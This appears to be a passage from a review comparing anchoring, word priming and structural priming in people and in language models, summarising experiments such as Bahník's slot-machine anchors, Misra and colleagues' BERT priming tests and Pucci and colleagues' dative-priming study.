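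Their third experiment timed 67 participants. Comparing the target with a plausible anchor should require some thought about the target, which would slow down the comparison but speed up the estimate afterwards. An absurd anchor, such as a length of 45,000 kilometres for the River Elbe, is easy to reject without thinking about the Elbe. As predicted, people took longer to compare the target with a plausible anchor but then gave an estimate more quickly. If the paper's logarithms are of milliseconds, a typical estimate took about 4.4 seconds after a plausible anchor and 6.6 seconds after an absurd one. However, the absurd anchors influenced estimates at least as strongly, even though they should have brought few relevant facts to mind. The theory therefore needs some other process, perhaps adjustment, to explain their effect.

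The most damaging evidence against selective accessibility comes from Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*. They tested for an effect that they thought should appear if the theory is right. Four experiments failed to show it, and so did a fifth with a different method. They did not repeat the Brandenburg Gate experiment, and FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* identifies the study they tried to replicate as a separate one. Their failures therefore don't refute the evidence from the Brandenburg Gate experiment, though that evidence remains weak.

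Other evidence supports selective accessibility. In *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (2016), Štěpán Bahník and Fritz Strack reasoned that a comparison should have no effect if it only reminds people of what they would have thought of anyway. They asked participants to compare New York's average annual temperature with a very high one, which would bring hot summer days to mind. This raised estimates of the city's winter temperature but not of its summer temperature. People estimating a summer temperature think of hot days unprompted. Simple adjustment from the anchor doesn't predict this difference.

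### A distorted scale

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor distorts the number scale people use to answer, without changing their beliefs about the target. Someone who has just thought about a weight of 5 pounds will find that 1,000 pounds seems heavier than it otherwise would. When they estimate a giraffe's weight, their impression of the giraffe is the same as before, but they choose a smaller number to express it.

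*Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) describes the evidence for this theory. People give a different estimate of a giraffe's weight if they have just estimated a raccoon's, although facts about raccoons are not much help with giraffes. An anchor also affects the estimated price of a camera about as much when people compare the anchor with the price of a GPS device as when they compare it with the price of the camera. Selective accessibility does not easily explain either finding. An anchor usually has no effect if people give their estimate on a different scale, as one would expect if the anchor changed only how they use the numbers.

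Such a distortion should be brief, because each new number on the scale would distort it again. Bahník used this prediction to test the theory on 512 people in Prague. For each of 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower, participants spun a virtual slot machine that produced a random number from 1 to 1,000, then said whether the object's size in metres was larger or smaller. They estimated the sizes only after all 13 comparisons, in the same order, so twelve questions about other objects always separated an anchor from its estimate.

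Moving from the lowest possible original anchor to the highest still raised an estimate by about 234 metres (95% confidence interval 173 to 294). If the scale was distorted, the answer a participant had just given should have mattered more, but its effect was only about 35 metres and wasn't robust. This pattern is hard to explain by distortion, but it fits with people recalling facts during the comparison, since those facts could still have been easy to remember.

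A defender of the theory could reply that participants remembered each anchor and thought of it again when estimating, which would distort the scale a second time. Participants might also have treated each object as having its own scale. Frederick and Mochon limit the effect to similar things, and found that estimating a tricycle's weight has no effect on estimates for a giraffe. But Bahník points out that several of the questions were about the heights of large structures. If the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa don't share a scale, the theory applies to far fewer cases than its supporters thought.

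The New York experiment also counts against scale distortion, since a distorted temperature scale should affect summer and winter alike. The theory is still a good explanation of how one estimate can influence the next, as with the raccoon and the giraffe, but distortion probably plays a small part at most in the standard anchoring task.

### The anchor as a hint

People generally expect a question to have a point. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation depends on speakers trying to be relevant. If someone asks whether a river is longer than 1,200 miles, a listener can reasonably assume that its length is not far from 1,200, because a question with an obvious answer would be pointless. Even when the number came from the wheel of fortune, a participant might reason that the experimenter would not have asked about 65% if it were clearly wrong.

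On this account, anchoring is a sensible response to what looks like evidence, and it should disappear once people believe the number means nothing. The best support is that visibly random anchors, such as the dice rolls in the wine experiment, have often had no effect on prices.

But people sometimes follow numbers they could hardly mistake for hints. Bahník's participants watched a slot machine generate their anchors. In a 1989 experiment by Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker, the experimenter openly added 400 to the last three digits of each participant's telephone number and asked whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe came before or after that year. Participants with higher numbers gave later dates. Simmons and colleagues told students that the anchors were uninformative and still found an average index of 0.51 among those who didn't know whether the answer was above or below the anchor.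 Strack and Mussweiler also saw their absurd anchors as evidence against the hint explanation, since nobody would seriously suggest that the Elbe is 45,000 kilometres long.

People may still anchor more strongly when a number seems to be a meaningful hint. Bahník's slot machine shifted estimates by 234 metres, an anchoring index of about 0.23, which is less than half the index Jacowitz and Kahneman found with unexplained numbers. The slot machine's obvious randomness could explain part of that gap, but the different questions and the long delay could also have contributed.

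### Stopping early to save effort

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) argue that stopping adjustment early, which the adjustment theory treats as a failing, may be a rational use of limited time. A more accurate estimate takes longer to reach, and at some point the improvement is no longer worth the extra time. They call their mathematical model of this trade-off resource-rational anchoring-and-adjustment.

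The model represents what a person knows as a probability distribution over possible answers, some more plausible than others. The person starts at the anchor and considers a small random change. If the new number is more plausible, they accept it. If it is less plausible, they may still accept it, with a probability equal to its plausibility divided by that of the current number. They then consider another change. Statisticians use this procedure, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, to draw samples from complicated distributions. After enough steps, the samples no longer depend on the starting point.

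Individual steps can go the wrong way, but on average the influence of the anchor shrinks by a roughly constant proportion each time:

$$\text{average estimate after } t \text{ steps} = b + (a - b)\,r^t$$

Here $a$ is the anchor, $b$ is the average estimate the person would reach with unlimited thinking time, and $r$ is the share of the gap that remains after each step. If each step costs $c$, measured in the same units as the error, a simplified version of the total cost is:

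$$\text{total cost} = |a - b|\,r^t + ct$$

As a person adjusts an estimate step by step, the error falls quickly at first and then more slowly, while the effort spent thinking rises steadily. The rational number of steps is the one that minimises the sum of error and effort.

Suppose someone's knowledge suggests that a river is 1,000 miles long, and the anchor is 2,000. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining gap, so $r$ is 0.8, and the person minds the effort of each step as much as an error of 120 miles. These numbers are invented for illustration.

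| Steps | Average estimate (miles) | Remaining error | Cost of thinking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,800 | 800 | 120 | 920 |
| 2 | 1,640 | 640 | 240 | 880 |
| 3 | 1,512 | 512 | 360 | 872 |
| 4 | 1,410 | 410 | 480 | 890 |
| 5 | 1,328 | 328 | 600 | 928 |

The best choice is to stop after three steps and answer about 1,512 miles, because a fourth step would reduce the error by 102 miles but take effort equivalent to 120 miles of error. If the person took three steps from a low anchor as well, the anchoring index would be 0.8³, or about 0.51, which is typical of human experiments. If a prize made accuracy twice as valuable, the effort of each step would be equivalent to only 60 miles of error. The best number of steps would then rise to six, and the estimate would fall to about 1,262 miles.

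The full model also explains why prizes often fail to help. When people know very little, numbers on either side of a plausible anchor seem about equally likely to them. They then accept steps in the wrong direction almost as readily as steps in the right one, so extra steps achieve little. Simmons and colleagues had a similar explanation, but in the model people don't need to think about which direction is correct.

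The researchers fitted the model to Jacowitz and Kahneman's 15 questions. It gave an average anchoring index of 0.53, close to the real average, and predicted moderately well which questions would produce the most anchoring. But they chose the step size and the penalty for time spent to match the data, and the values varied enormously between experiments. The best fit for Jacowitz and Kahneman's study was 29 steps. For the 100-dollar prize experiment, it was 5 steps without the prize and 1,000 with it. Even then, the model predicted that the prize would reduce anchoring by 42%, but the actual reduction was 8%.

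Lieder and colleagues also tested the theory's central prediction in two new experiments. People adjusted less when the penalty for taking time was high and more when the penalty for errors was high, whether or not they had supplied the anchor themselves. This is the best direct support for the theory, though Röseler and colleagues object that the task was so unlike the usual one that it may not have measured anchoring. Their own finding that time limits make no difference is the main evidence against the theory. The theory also accounts for the reported effects of warnings and mental distraction, but these support it less now that a replication has failed to find either effect.

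Even if the model is right that stopping early can be rational, it may still be irrational to start from a random number. One possible defence of doing so is that finding a better starting point also takes effort, and may be impossible for someone who knows almost nothing about the subject.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about how knowledge, rewards and random anchors affect estimates. Some entries below are inferences from the theories, including the scale distortion entries on knowledge and rewards, which that theory does not directly address.

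| Explanation | More knowledge of the target | Rewards for accuracy | Anchor known to be random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Less anchoring, because fewer answers seem plausible | Less anchoring if the direction is clear | Still has an effect if people start from it |
| Selective accessibility | No anchoring if people know the answer | Little change | Still has an effect if people consider it as a possible answer |
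| Scale distortion | Little protection unless people know the exact figure | Little change | Still has an effect until another number replaces it |
| Hint from the experimenter | Less anchoring, because people need the hint less | Little change while the hint seems useful | No effect |
| Saving effort | Less anchoring | Less anchoring, especially if the direction is clear | Still has an effect if people start from it |

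The column on knowledge is the least useful for choosing between the theories, because nearly all of them predict that people who know more will anchor less. Random anchors are a better test of the hint explanation. To separate selective accessibility from scale distortion, an experimenter can ask for an estimate on a different dimension from the anchor, as with the Brandenburg Gate, or put other numbers between the anchor and the estimate, as Bahník did.

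Researchers can run all of these tests on a language model by changing the prompt. Rewards are harder to reproduce, because a model does not give up its own time to reach a better answer, and promising it a prize may only change the style of its reply. Varying how much reasoning the model writes before it answers is a closer equivalent. If this reasoning works like human adjustment, more of it should bring the estimate closer to the one the model gives without an anchor. But more reasoning could also strengthen anchoring if the model uses it to list facts that fit the anchor.

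## Doctor and nurse: word priming in people and in language models

People recognise a word faster when they see it with a related one. The classic demonstration is Meyer and Schvaneveldt's *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words* (1971). Twelve high school students saw two strings of letters, one above the other, and pressed a "yes" key if both were words. Some pairs were closely associated, such as "nurse" and "doctor" or "bread" and "butter". The researchers made the unrelated pairs, such as "nurse" and "butter", by swapping words between these pairs, so the same words appeared in both conditions. Other trials included made-up words such as "marb".

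The students took an average of 855 milliseconds to respond to associated pairs and 940 to unrelated pairs, a difference of 85 milliseconds. The difference was over 30 milliseconds for 11 of the 12 students. In a second experiment, another 12 students judged whether the two strings were of the same kind (both words or both made up), and they responded 117 milliseconds faster to associated pairs. The result was interesting because neither task requires thinking about what the words mean.

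The students rejected a pair 183 milliseconds faster when the made-up word was on top than when it was below a real one, so they apparently read the top string first. The top word therefore acted as the prime and the bottom word as the target. Later experiments usually show the prime by itself first, to control the delay before the target appears.

### Activation and expectation

Meyer and Schvaneveldt suggested two ways in which memory might produce the faster responses. Retrieving one word might excite others stored nearby, or memory might work like a magnetic tape, which takes longer to wind to a distant location. Their data could not show which explanation was right, but the first became the standard one. It is known as spreading activation, and it treats memory as a network of linked words. Reading "doctor" activates that word, and some of the activation passes along the links to "nurse",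 so "nurse" needs less further activation for the reader to recognise it.

People might also use the prime to predict the target. Someone who sees "doctor" could deliberately prepare for a medical word, which takes time and could slow them down if they guess wrong. In 1977, the psychologist James Neely separated this expectation from spreading activation by telling participants to expect part of a building, such as "door", after the word "body". When the target followed about a quarter of a second after the prime, "body" sped up responses to "heart", although nobody was expecting a body part, but not to "door". With a delay of about 700 milliseconds, "body" sped up responses to "door" and slowed down responses to "heart". Old associations seem to act quickly and without effort, while expectations take longer to form and can override them.

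### The size and reliability of the effect

*The semantic priming project* (Hutchison, Balota and colleagues, 2013) has the best data on the size of the effect in English. The project tested 768 people at four American universities on 1,661 target words. Two thirds made lexical decisions, and the rest read the targets aloud. Each target followed a strong associate, a weaker associate or an unrelated word. A strong associate was a prime to which people most often responded with the target when asked to say the first word that came to mind.

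| Task | Delay from prime to target | Saving after strong associate | Saving after weaker associate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical decision | 200 ms | 29 ms | 19 ms |
| Lexical decision | 1,200 ms | 21 ms | 15 ms |
| Reading aloud | 200 ms | 9 ms | 3 ms |
| Reading aloud | 1,200 ms | 9 ms | 4 ms |

These savings are based on the average response times in the paper. Its discussion section gives slightly lower figures of 26 and 20 milliseconds for lexical decisions after strong associates. Either way, the effect is much smaller than the 85 milliseconds found in 1971. It is also smaller than the 42 and 60 milliseconds that some of the same researchers found at the two delays in a 2008 study. Hutchison and colleagues are unsure why, but note that the 2008 study used only strong associates, while theirs mixed strong and weak ones.

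Priming is also far from proportional to the strength of the association. On average, 31% of people give the target as their first response to its strong associate and 5% to its weaker one, but at the short delay the saving from the strong associate was only about 50% larger.

The effect was larger for lexical decisions than for reading aloud, perhaps because people can compare the target with the prime once they see it. In every 100 trials of the lexical decision task, about 50 targets were made-up words, 25 were real words related to the prime and 25 were unrelated real words. A participant who noticed a relation could therefore be sure that the target was a real word, while a target with no relation to the prime was made up two times out of three. Reading aloud doesn't require deciding whether the target is a word, so noticing a relation doesn't help in the same way.

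The average effect is very dependable, and Buchanan and colleagues have since found it in 19 languages, but the effect for any particular pair is much less so. Heyman (2018) reports that the reliability of the savings for individual pairs in the Semantic Priming Project was between 0.08 and 0.35, on a scale where 1 means that a repeat of the experiment would rank the pairs identically. Even a perfect prediction can correlate with an unreliable measurement only up to the square root of the reliability, which here is between 0.28 and 0.59. A language model's predictions could therefore be right for most pairs and still match the human data poorly pair by pair.

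### Turning the task into a prompt

Researchers have replaced reaction time with probability in several ways. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, used word pairs from the Semantic Priming Project to test BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. They put a prime in front of a sentence with a gap, such as "airplane. I want to become a ___", and looked up the probability of the target, "pilot". They then replaced "airplane" with an unrelated word, "table". Their measure of priming is equivalent to:

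$$\text{facilitation} = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{target} \mid \text{related prime, sentence})}{P(\text{target} \mid \text{unrelated prime, sentence})}$$

A score of 1 means the target is twice as likely after the related prime, and a negative score means it is less likely.

BERT showed clear priming when the sentence gave few clues to the missing word. The effect was largest for "the last word of this sentence is ___", which could end with almost anything, and it shrank as the sentence made the missing word easier to guess. Priming with "The next word is airplane" generally had a stronger effect than priming with "airplane" alone.

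When the sentence strongly suggested the target, a related prime often made the target less likely. For the sentence "dana was a young artist who spent many hours a day ___", the larger version of BERT gave "painting" a probability of 0.79 after the unrelated prime "champagne" but only 0.10 after "drawing", a facilitation score of about −3. The probability of "drawing" itself rose to 0.88. For "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast", "bacon" had a probability of 0.78 after "meteorite" but dropped out of the top five after "pork". The most likely word was then "eggs", which was already in the sentence.

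Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze had reported a similar problem with factual questions earlier in 2020. In an example that Misra and colleagues quote, BERT correctly completed "Platonism is named after ___" with "Plato", but answered "Cicero" when the word "Cicero?" came first. Kassner and Schütze called such words misprimes.

Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, stayed closer to the original task by asking GPT-3, OpenAI's model of the time, whether a sequence of letters could form a word. They measured its confidence in the correct answer:

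$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

GPT-3's confidence about ordinary words was already too high for priming to raise it noticeably, so the researchers put 5, 10 or 15 spaces between the letters. They presented the prime in three ways. One prompt stated that the prime was a word, another included it as the answer to an earlier request for an arbitrary word, and the third just put it before the question. The table gives the average confidence after an unrelated prime and then after a related one.

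| How the prime appeared | 4-letter targets | 5-letter targets | 6-letter targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a statement that it is a word | 0.56, 0.76 | 0.62, 0.81 | 0.66, 0.81 |
| As an answer to an earlier request | 0.78, 0.85 | 0.81, 0.85 | 0.81, 0.85 |
| Alone | 0.79, 0.74 | 0.79, 0.78 | 0.78, 0.76 |

The first two forms produced priming. The third did not, and for four-letter words it produced a small but statistically significant effect in the opposite direction. Shaki and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may give little weight to a word that seems out of place. People, by contrast, can be primed by a single word shown on a screen without context.

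The strongest result may have occurred because the statement made unrelated primes harmful instead of making related ones helpful. In the prompts with a statement, confidence after a related prime was about the same as in the other prompts, or slightly lower. The difference between related and unrelated primes came mainly from unusually low confidence after unrelated ones. However, there was no control prompt to test this explanation, and the set of words analysed varied slightly between prompts.

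Two other details weaken the study. In their significance tests, the researchers counted six differently punctuated versions of each question as separate observations, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. To check that GPT-3 understood the task, they used five-letter strings without vowels, which are much easier to reject than "marb". The results could reflect a greater tendency to say "yes" after a related prime rather than better word recognition.

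Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, tested which meaning of an ambiguous word a model would use. "Post", for example, can mean a job or the mail. The researchers showed ChatGPT and Vicuna, a smaller open model, a set of sentences. The set included either "The man accepted the post in the accountancy firm", the same sentence with "job" instead of "post", or neither. They later asked for a word associated with "post" and counted answers that fitted the job meaning. They did the same with 38 other ambiguous words and ran the experiment 1,000 times.

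| Earlier sentence | ChatGPT | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Used the ambiguous word ("post") | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Used a synonym ("job") | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.33 | 0.15 |

Answers given after the synonym did not differ statistically significantly from those given after no sentence at all. So the change in answers came mostly from having seen that particular word with that particular meaning, not just from having read about jobs. People show the same effect. The experiment is better protected against contamination than most, because the researchers repeated their analysis without the examples printed in the original human study and found the same pattern.

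### Whether word priming is a bias

Unlike the pull of an irrelevant anchor, word priming is not necessarily an error, because related words do occur together in text. Suppose that "nurse" makes up 1 in 1,000 of the words that come shortly after "doctor", but only 1 in 25,000 of those shortly after "table" (the numbers are invented). The ratio is 25, so a perfect predictor would have a facilitation score of log₂ 25, or about 4.6. Pretraining penalises a model more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the word that came next, and the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Training therefore pushes the score towards 4.6, and a model with a score of 0 would be worse at predicting text.

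This co-occurrence explanation easily accounts for most of the results above. Misra and colleagues offer it as one possible reason why some kinds of related words affected BERT more than others. Another is that BERT had learned something more abstract about how the words are related. Co-occurrence also explains why priming faded in informative sentences. Once a sentence mentions opening a door, adding "lock" makes "key" only slightly more likely. And if a conversation has just used "post" to mean a job, it is sensible to assume that the next "post" means a job too.

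Priming may not be a bias in people either. In the Semantic Priming Project, a target related to the prime was always a word, so responding faster to it was a good strategy. Outside the laboratory, a reader who is prepared for "nurse" after "doctor" usually saves time.

The word "bias" fits better when a prime displaces an answer that the model would otherwise have got right. Cicero, for example, has nothing to do with the origin of the word "Platonism", and "eggs, eggs, and toast" makes less sense as a breakfast than "eggs, bacon, and toast". GPT-3's lexical decisions are harder to classify. Whether a string of letters is a word doesn't depend on what came before it, so a model that could read the letters perfectly should have ignored the prime. But the extra spaces made the letters hard to read, so a related prime was reasonable evidence of what they spelled.

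These failures come from very old models. They show that priming can cause errors, but not how often it does so in 2026 models.

### What the match with people shows

Models and people resemble each other in their output. Word pairs that speed up human responses also raise the target's probability in BERT, and GPT-3 was more confident about related words in two of the three kinds of prompt. But very different systems could show the same resemblance. Latent semantic analysis, a statistical method from the 1990s, scores the similarity of two words by the texts they appear in. Hutchison and colleagues report an average score of 0.39 for their strongly associated pairs and 0.09 for the same words in unrelated pairs. By the standards of the model studies, this difference counts as priming, even though the method does not read or recognise words.

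*The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (2024) describes a network built from word associations that language models produced. To simulate priming through spreading activation, the researchers activate "doctor" in this network and measure how much activation reaches "nurse". This is a useful check on the associations, but the activation spreads through a network that the researchers built, so it is not evidence that anything similar happens inside a language model.

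Word priming might have the same origin in people and in language models, since people also learn from the language around them. *Study 2.1*, an online chapter on semantic priming, offers some support for this. It describes a 2021 analysis by Petilli and colleagues in which similarity calculated from language produced the largest priming effect in human lexical decisions. However, visual similarity had a weaker effect of its own at the short delay, and a model trained only on text has had no visual input about the things words refer to.

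People and models also seem to differ in which pairs prime best. Hutchison and colleagues describe a study by Lara Jones and Sabrina Golonka that compared pairs from common phrases ("cherry" and "pit"), pairs from the same scene ("rooster" and "farm") and pairs from the same category ("cougar" and "lion"). The phrase pairs occur side by side most often, yet all three types produced similar priming in people. When the sentence gave no other clue to the missing word, BERT was noticeably more sensitive to synonyms, opposites and members of the same category than to phrases. In 2023, Jan Digutsch and Michal Kosinski similarly found that overlap in meaning predicted GPT-3's priming better than association did, and more strongly than in people. Pucci, Li and Sinclair cite that study in *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) as evidence that models are at least as susceptible to word priming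 as people are.

This counts against only the simplest version of the co-occurrence explanation. "Cougar" and "lion" may rarely appear next to each other, but they appear in similar sentences, and a model that predicts text well has to learn that too.

The most direct evidence about mechanism comes from repeated words rather than related ones. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) tested 15 open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, of which seven were only pretrained and eight were instruction-tuned. Each model classified nouns as living or nonliving, and each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words in between. Ren and Wang measured the log probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. For comparison, 40 people classified 10 of the nouns.

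Repetition cut people's average response time from 648 to 539 milliseconds, but it helped less when more words came in between. In the pretrained models, repetition increased the correct answer's lead by 5.0 to 6.9, regardless of how many words came in between. In most of the instruction-tuned models, the benefit faded with distance, as it did in people, but in two of them repetition ended up worsening performance, which never happened in people. Repetition also helped people more with rare words than with common ones, but this was not true of the models.

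Ren and Wang then hid the models' earlier answers but left the repeated nouns in place. The benefit of repetition in the pretrained models fell to about 15% of its former size, so most of it had depended on access to their earlier answers for the same word. In seven of the eight instruction-tuned models, repetition now made performance worse. Ren and Wang also disabled the attention heads (components that draw on earlier parts of the text) that locate previous occurrences of a word. This sharply reduced priming in the pretrained models but not in the instruction-tuned ones.

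These are small models, and repeating a word is a simpler kind of priming than following "doctor" with "nurse". Still, two versions of the same model can both respond better to a repeated word while relying on different internal components. A model and a person have far less in common, so similar results from them are even weaker evidence of a shared mechanism.

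## Reusing sentence structure: a priming effect that can be compared closely

Structural priming can occur even when the two sentences share no words. Linguists call "the teacher gave the book to the girl" a prepositional dative, because the recipient follows "to" or "for", and "the teacher gave the girl the book" a double-object dative. The two forms mean nearly the same thing, so the choice between them can show whether an earlier sentence had an influence.

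In 1986, the psychologist Kathryn Bock had participants repeat sentences aloud and describe unrelated pictures in between, telling them it was a memory test. They were more likely to describe a picture with a prepositional dative after repeating "a rock star sold some cocaine to an undercover agent", and with a double-object dative after repeating "a rock star sold an undercover agent some cocaine". Bock reported in 1989 that the effect does not depend on repeating small words such as "to".

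Mahowald, James and colleagues pooled 343 experimental conditions with over 5,000 participants in *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming in language production* (2016). They measured priming by its effect on the odds of a structure, meaning how often people use it divided by how often they use the alternative. If people use the passive 20% of the time after an active sentence and 34% after a passive one, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.52, an odds ratio of about 2.1. The average ratio was 1.67 when prime and target had no important words in common and 3.26 when they did. If people use a structure 50% of the time after a prime with the alternative structure, these ratios imply that they use it 63% or 77% of the time after a prime with the same structure. The increase therefore combines the effects of both primes.

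The meta-analysis found no sign of serious selective reporting. It estimated that studies of whether priming exists had an 82% chance of detecting a true effect, while studies of what strengthens or weakens priming had only a 53% chance. A single study of the second kind is therefore weak evidence.

### What makes priming stronger in people

Repeating a word from the prime, especially the verb, makes priming stronger. Mahowald and colleagues found that this repetition was the most consistent influence on the size of the effect. *The lexical boost in structural priming* reports that repeating the verb strengthens priming but repeating the subject does not. The extra effect of a repeated word fades quickly, while the basic effect fades slowly.

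Priming is also stronger when the prime's structure is unexpected, which psychologists call the inverse frequency effect. *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* (Zhou, Frank and McCoy, 2024) uses the verb "give" as an example. "Give" appears more often in double-object datives, so "the doctor gave a book to the judge" should prime its structure more strongly than "the doctor gave the judge a book".

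This effect helps to distinguish two theories of structural priming. One is that a structure stays active in memory for a short time, which makes it easier to use again. As *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) explains, the standard version of this theory doesn't predict inverse frequency, because the leftover activation doesn't depend on how surprising the prime was. The other theory is that people keep learning from the sentences they encounter, and learn more when their predictions are further off. In a simplified form:

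$$\text{rise in expectation} = \text{learning rate} \times (1 - \text{expected probability})$$

Suppose a listener expects a double-object dative after "give" 80% of the time and has a learning rate of 0.1. Hearing a prepositional sentence raises the expectation of that form by 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 percentage points, while hearing a double-object sentence raises the expectation of a double object by only 2 points. Both theories could be partly right if brief activation explains the short-lived effect of a repeated verb and learning explains the rest.

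### Measuring structural priming in a model

Researchers can measure structural priming in a language model by comparing the probability of the same target sentence after two primes. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, defined the priming effect for a structure X, with Y as the alternative, as:

$$\text{priming effect}_X = \ln P(\text{target}_X \mid \text{prime}_X) - \ln P(\text{target}_X \mid \text{prime}_Y)$$

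The two primes have the same meaning and nearly the same words. A score of 0 means the prime's structure makes no difference, and a negative score means the target is more likely after the other structure. The probability of any whole sentence is tiny, so the invented example below uses units of 10⁻¹⁸.

| Target | Probability after prepositional prime | Probability after double-object prime | Priming effect |
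|---|---|---|---|
| "The baker gave the cake to the lady" | 6 | 8 | ln(6/8) ≈ −0.29 |
| "The baker gave the lady the cake" | 4 | 12 | ln(12/4) ≈ 1.10 |

This model seems to show strong priming for double-object datives and the reverse for prepositional ones. But Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, point out that scoring the whole sentence can distort the results. Both targets begin with "the baker gave the", which doesn't show which structure is coming. If those words are twice as likely after the double-object prime, this alone adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the double-object score and subtracts 0.69 from the prepositional one. Without the opening words, both scores are about 0.41.

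Sinclair and colleagues consider their scores directly comparable with the logarithm of the human odds ratio. However, the human figure describes a choice between two structures, so its closest equivalent is the sum of both scores, in which the opening words cancel out. In the example, the sum is 0.81, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.25.

### Early tests on language models

Sinclair and colleagues built a collection of about 1.3 million pairs of sentences. In the main set of datives, the prime and target shared no words, not even "a", "the", "to" or "for", and the researchers excluded words that people associate with each other. For example, the prime might be "a pilot bought a pie for an attorney" and the target "the professor sent the tea to the band". Any priming therefore had to come from something more abstract than repeated or related words.

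Most of the models, which included GPT-2 and others of its generation, showed some priming. In the large version of GPT-2, a matching prime made a prepositional target more likely 65% of the time and a double-object target more likely 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, also found priming between languages, which is hard to explain by repeated words.

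Sinclair and colleagues then varied the sentences in ways psychologists had already tried with people. Jumelet and colleagues repeated the word-overlap tests on newer models, including Llama 2 and Mistral.

| Change to the sentences | Effect on priming in people | Effect on priming in models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the verb | Stronger | Stronger |
| Repeat only words such as "the" and "to" | Little or no change | Much stronger |
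| Use a nonsensical prime | Little change | Weaker, or even reversed |
| Use several primes in a row | Stronger | Stronger |
| Put other sentences in between | Slow decline | Sharp decline for datives |

Sinclair and colleagues compared up to five matching primes with a single non-matching one, so some of the increase they found with several primes could have come from the longer context.

Jumelet and colleagues analysed 30,000 pairs and found that the models, like people, showed an inverse frequency effect. Priming was stronger when the model had assigned the prime a low probability, and when the prime's verb usually took the other structure. In people, prepositional datives typically show more priming than double-object ones, but the models showed the reverse. This imbalance was greater in the newer models than in GPT-2. Scoring only the part of the sentence where the structures differ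 reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

Zhou and colleagues tested inverse frequency in each model separately, using 92,400 pairs of sentences. They found no effect in three sizes of GPT-2, an inconsistent effect in Llama 2 and the clearest effect in GPT-3. In GPT-3, when the recipient was a pronoun, as in "gave him the book", priming would be about 8 percentage points stronger after a prime whose verb always took the other structure than after one whose verb never did. When the recipient was a noun, the result was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Jumelet and colleagues had pooled GPT-2 with larger models, which may be why they didn't notice that GPT-2 showed no effect.

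Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger models compute something like a prediction error as they read a prompt, even though their weights don't change. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that the effect could instead come from the pretraining text. If people adapt more to surprising sentences, their writing will contain that pattern, and a model could learn it. The sentence probabilities fit both explanations.

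### Priming in text that models write

These studies measured the probability that a model assigned to a sentence written by researchers. In September 2026, Pucci and colleagues tested whether priming also affects the sentences that models write themselves. They used seven models that had only been pretrained: Phi-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, two of EuroLLM and two of Qwen3, with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. Each model received a prime and then completed a sentence that began with words such as "The student sent the". A separate model labelled the completion as prepositional, double-object or neither.

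The table shows average results across the seven models, calculated from the paper's figures for each. In these tests, the prime was unrelated in meaning to the start of the target sentence.

| Completion | No prime | Prime without a dative | Prime with the other dative | Prime with the same dative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional | 9.1% | 8.7% | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Double-object | 2.6% | 2.6% | 4.3% | 9.0% |

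Every model used each structure more often after a matching prime than in any other condition. But much of the increase came from reading a dative of either kind. Even a double-object prime more than doubled the share of prepositional completions, perhaps because a sentence about giving makes another one more likely. Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of structure, which was 7.4 percentage points for prepositional datives and 4.7 for double-object datives. In relative terms, though, the double-object share rose more, roughly doubling while the prepositional share rose by just over a third. Inverse frequency predicts a stronger effect for the rarer form, so whether the result fits depends on whether one compares percentage points or ratios.

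An odds ratio avoids that choice. The ratio is about 2.9 if we leave out completions that were neither kind of dative, as Mahowald and colleagues did with other responses. That is much higher than the human average of 1.67 without repeated words and close to the average of 3.26 with them. The comparison is rough because the models were free to repeat words from the prime. Pucci and colleagues found that completions with the primed structure did repeat more of the prime's words.

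Priming appeared stronger when the target sentence began with a person from the prime, as in "... gave a toy to a man. The man sent the". After a matching prime, double-object completions rose from an average of 9.0% to 21.2%, and prepositional completions from 27.3% to 33.3%. This could be because the repeated noun strengthens priming, or because someone who has just received a toy is likely to pass it on.

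The automatic labels were also unreliable. When the researchers checked labels for three of the models by hand, 28% to 50% of the completions labelled prepositional were not prepositional. These errors matter less for comparisons between conditions if they were similar in each, but they make the exact percentages and the odds ratio uncertain. In a smaller set labelled by hand, unrelated primes led to more matching completions than no prime in all three models, but the increase was statistically significant only for prepositional datives in Phi-2.

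### How close the match is

Matching several patterns in human priming is better evidence of similarity than matching the average effect alone, because fewer simple mechanisms can produce them all. A simple program could match the human average exactly by making the odds of a structure 1.67 times higher after a matching prime than after a prime with the other structure, but it would respond equally to surprising and expected primes, and repeating the verb would make no difference. The larger models match the human patterns in part, since both unexpected structures and repeated verbs strengthen their priming.

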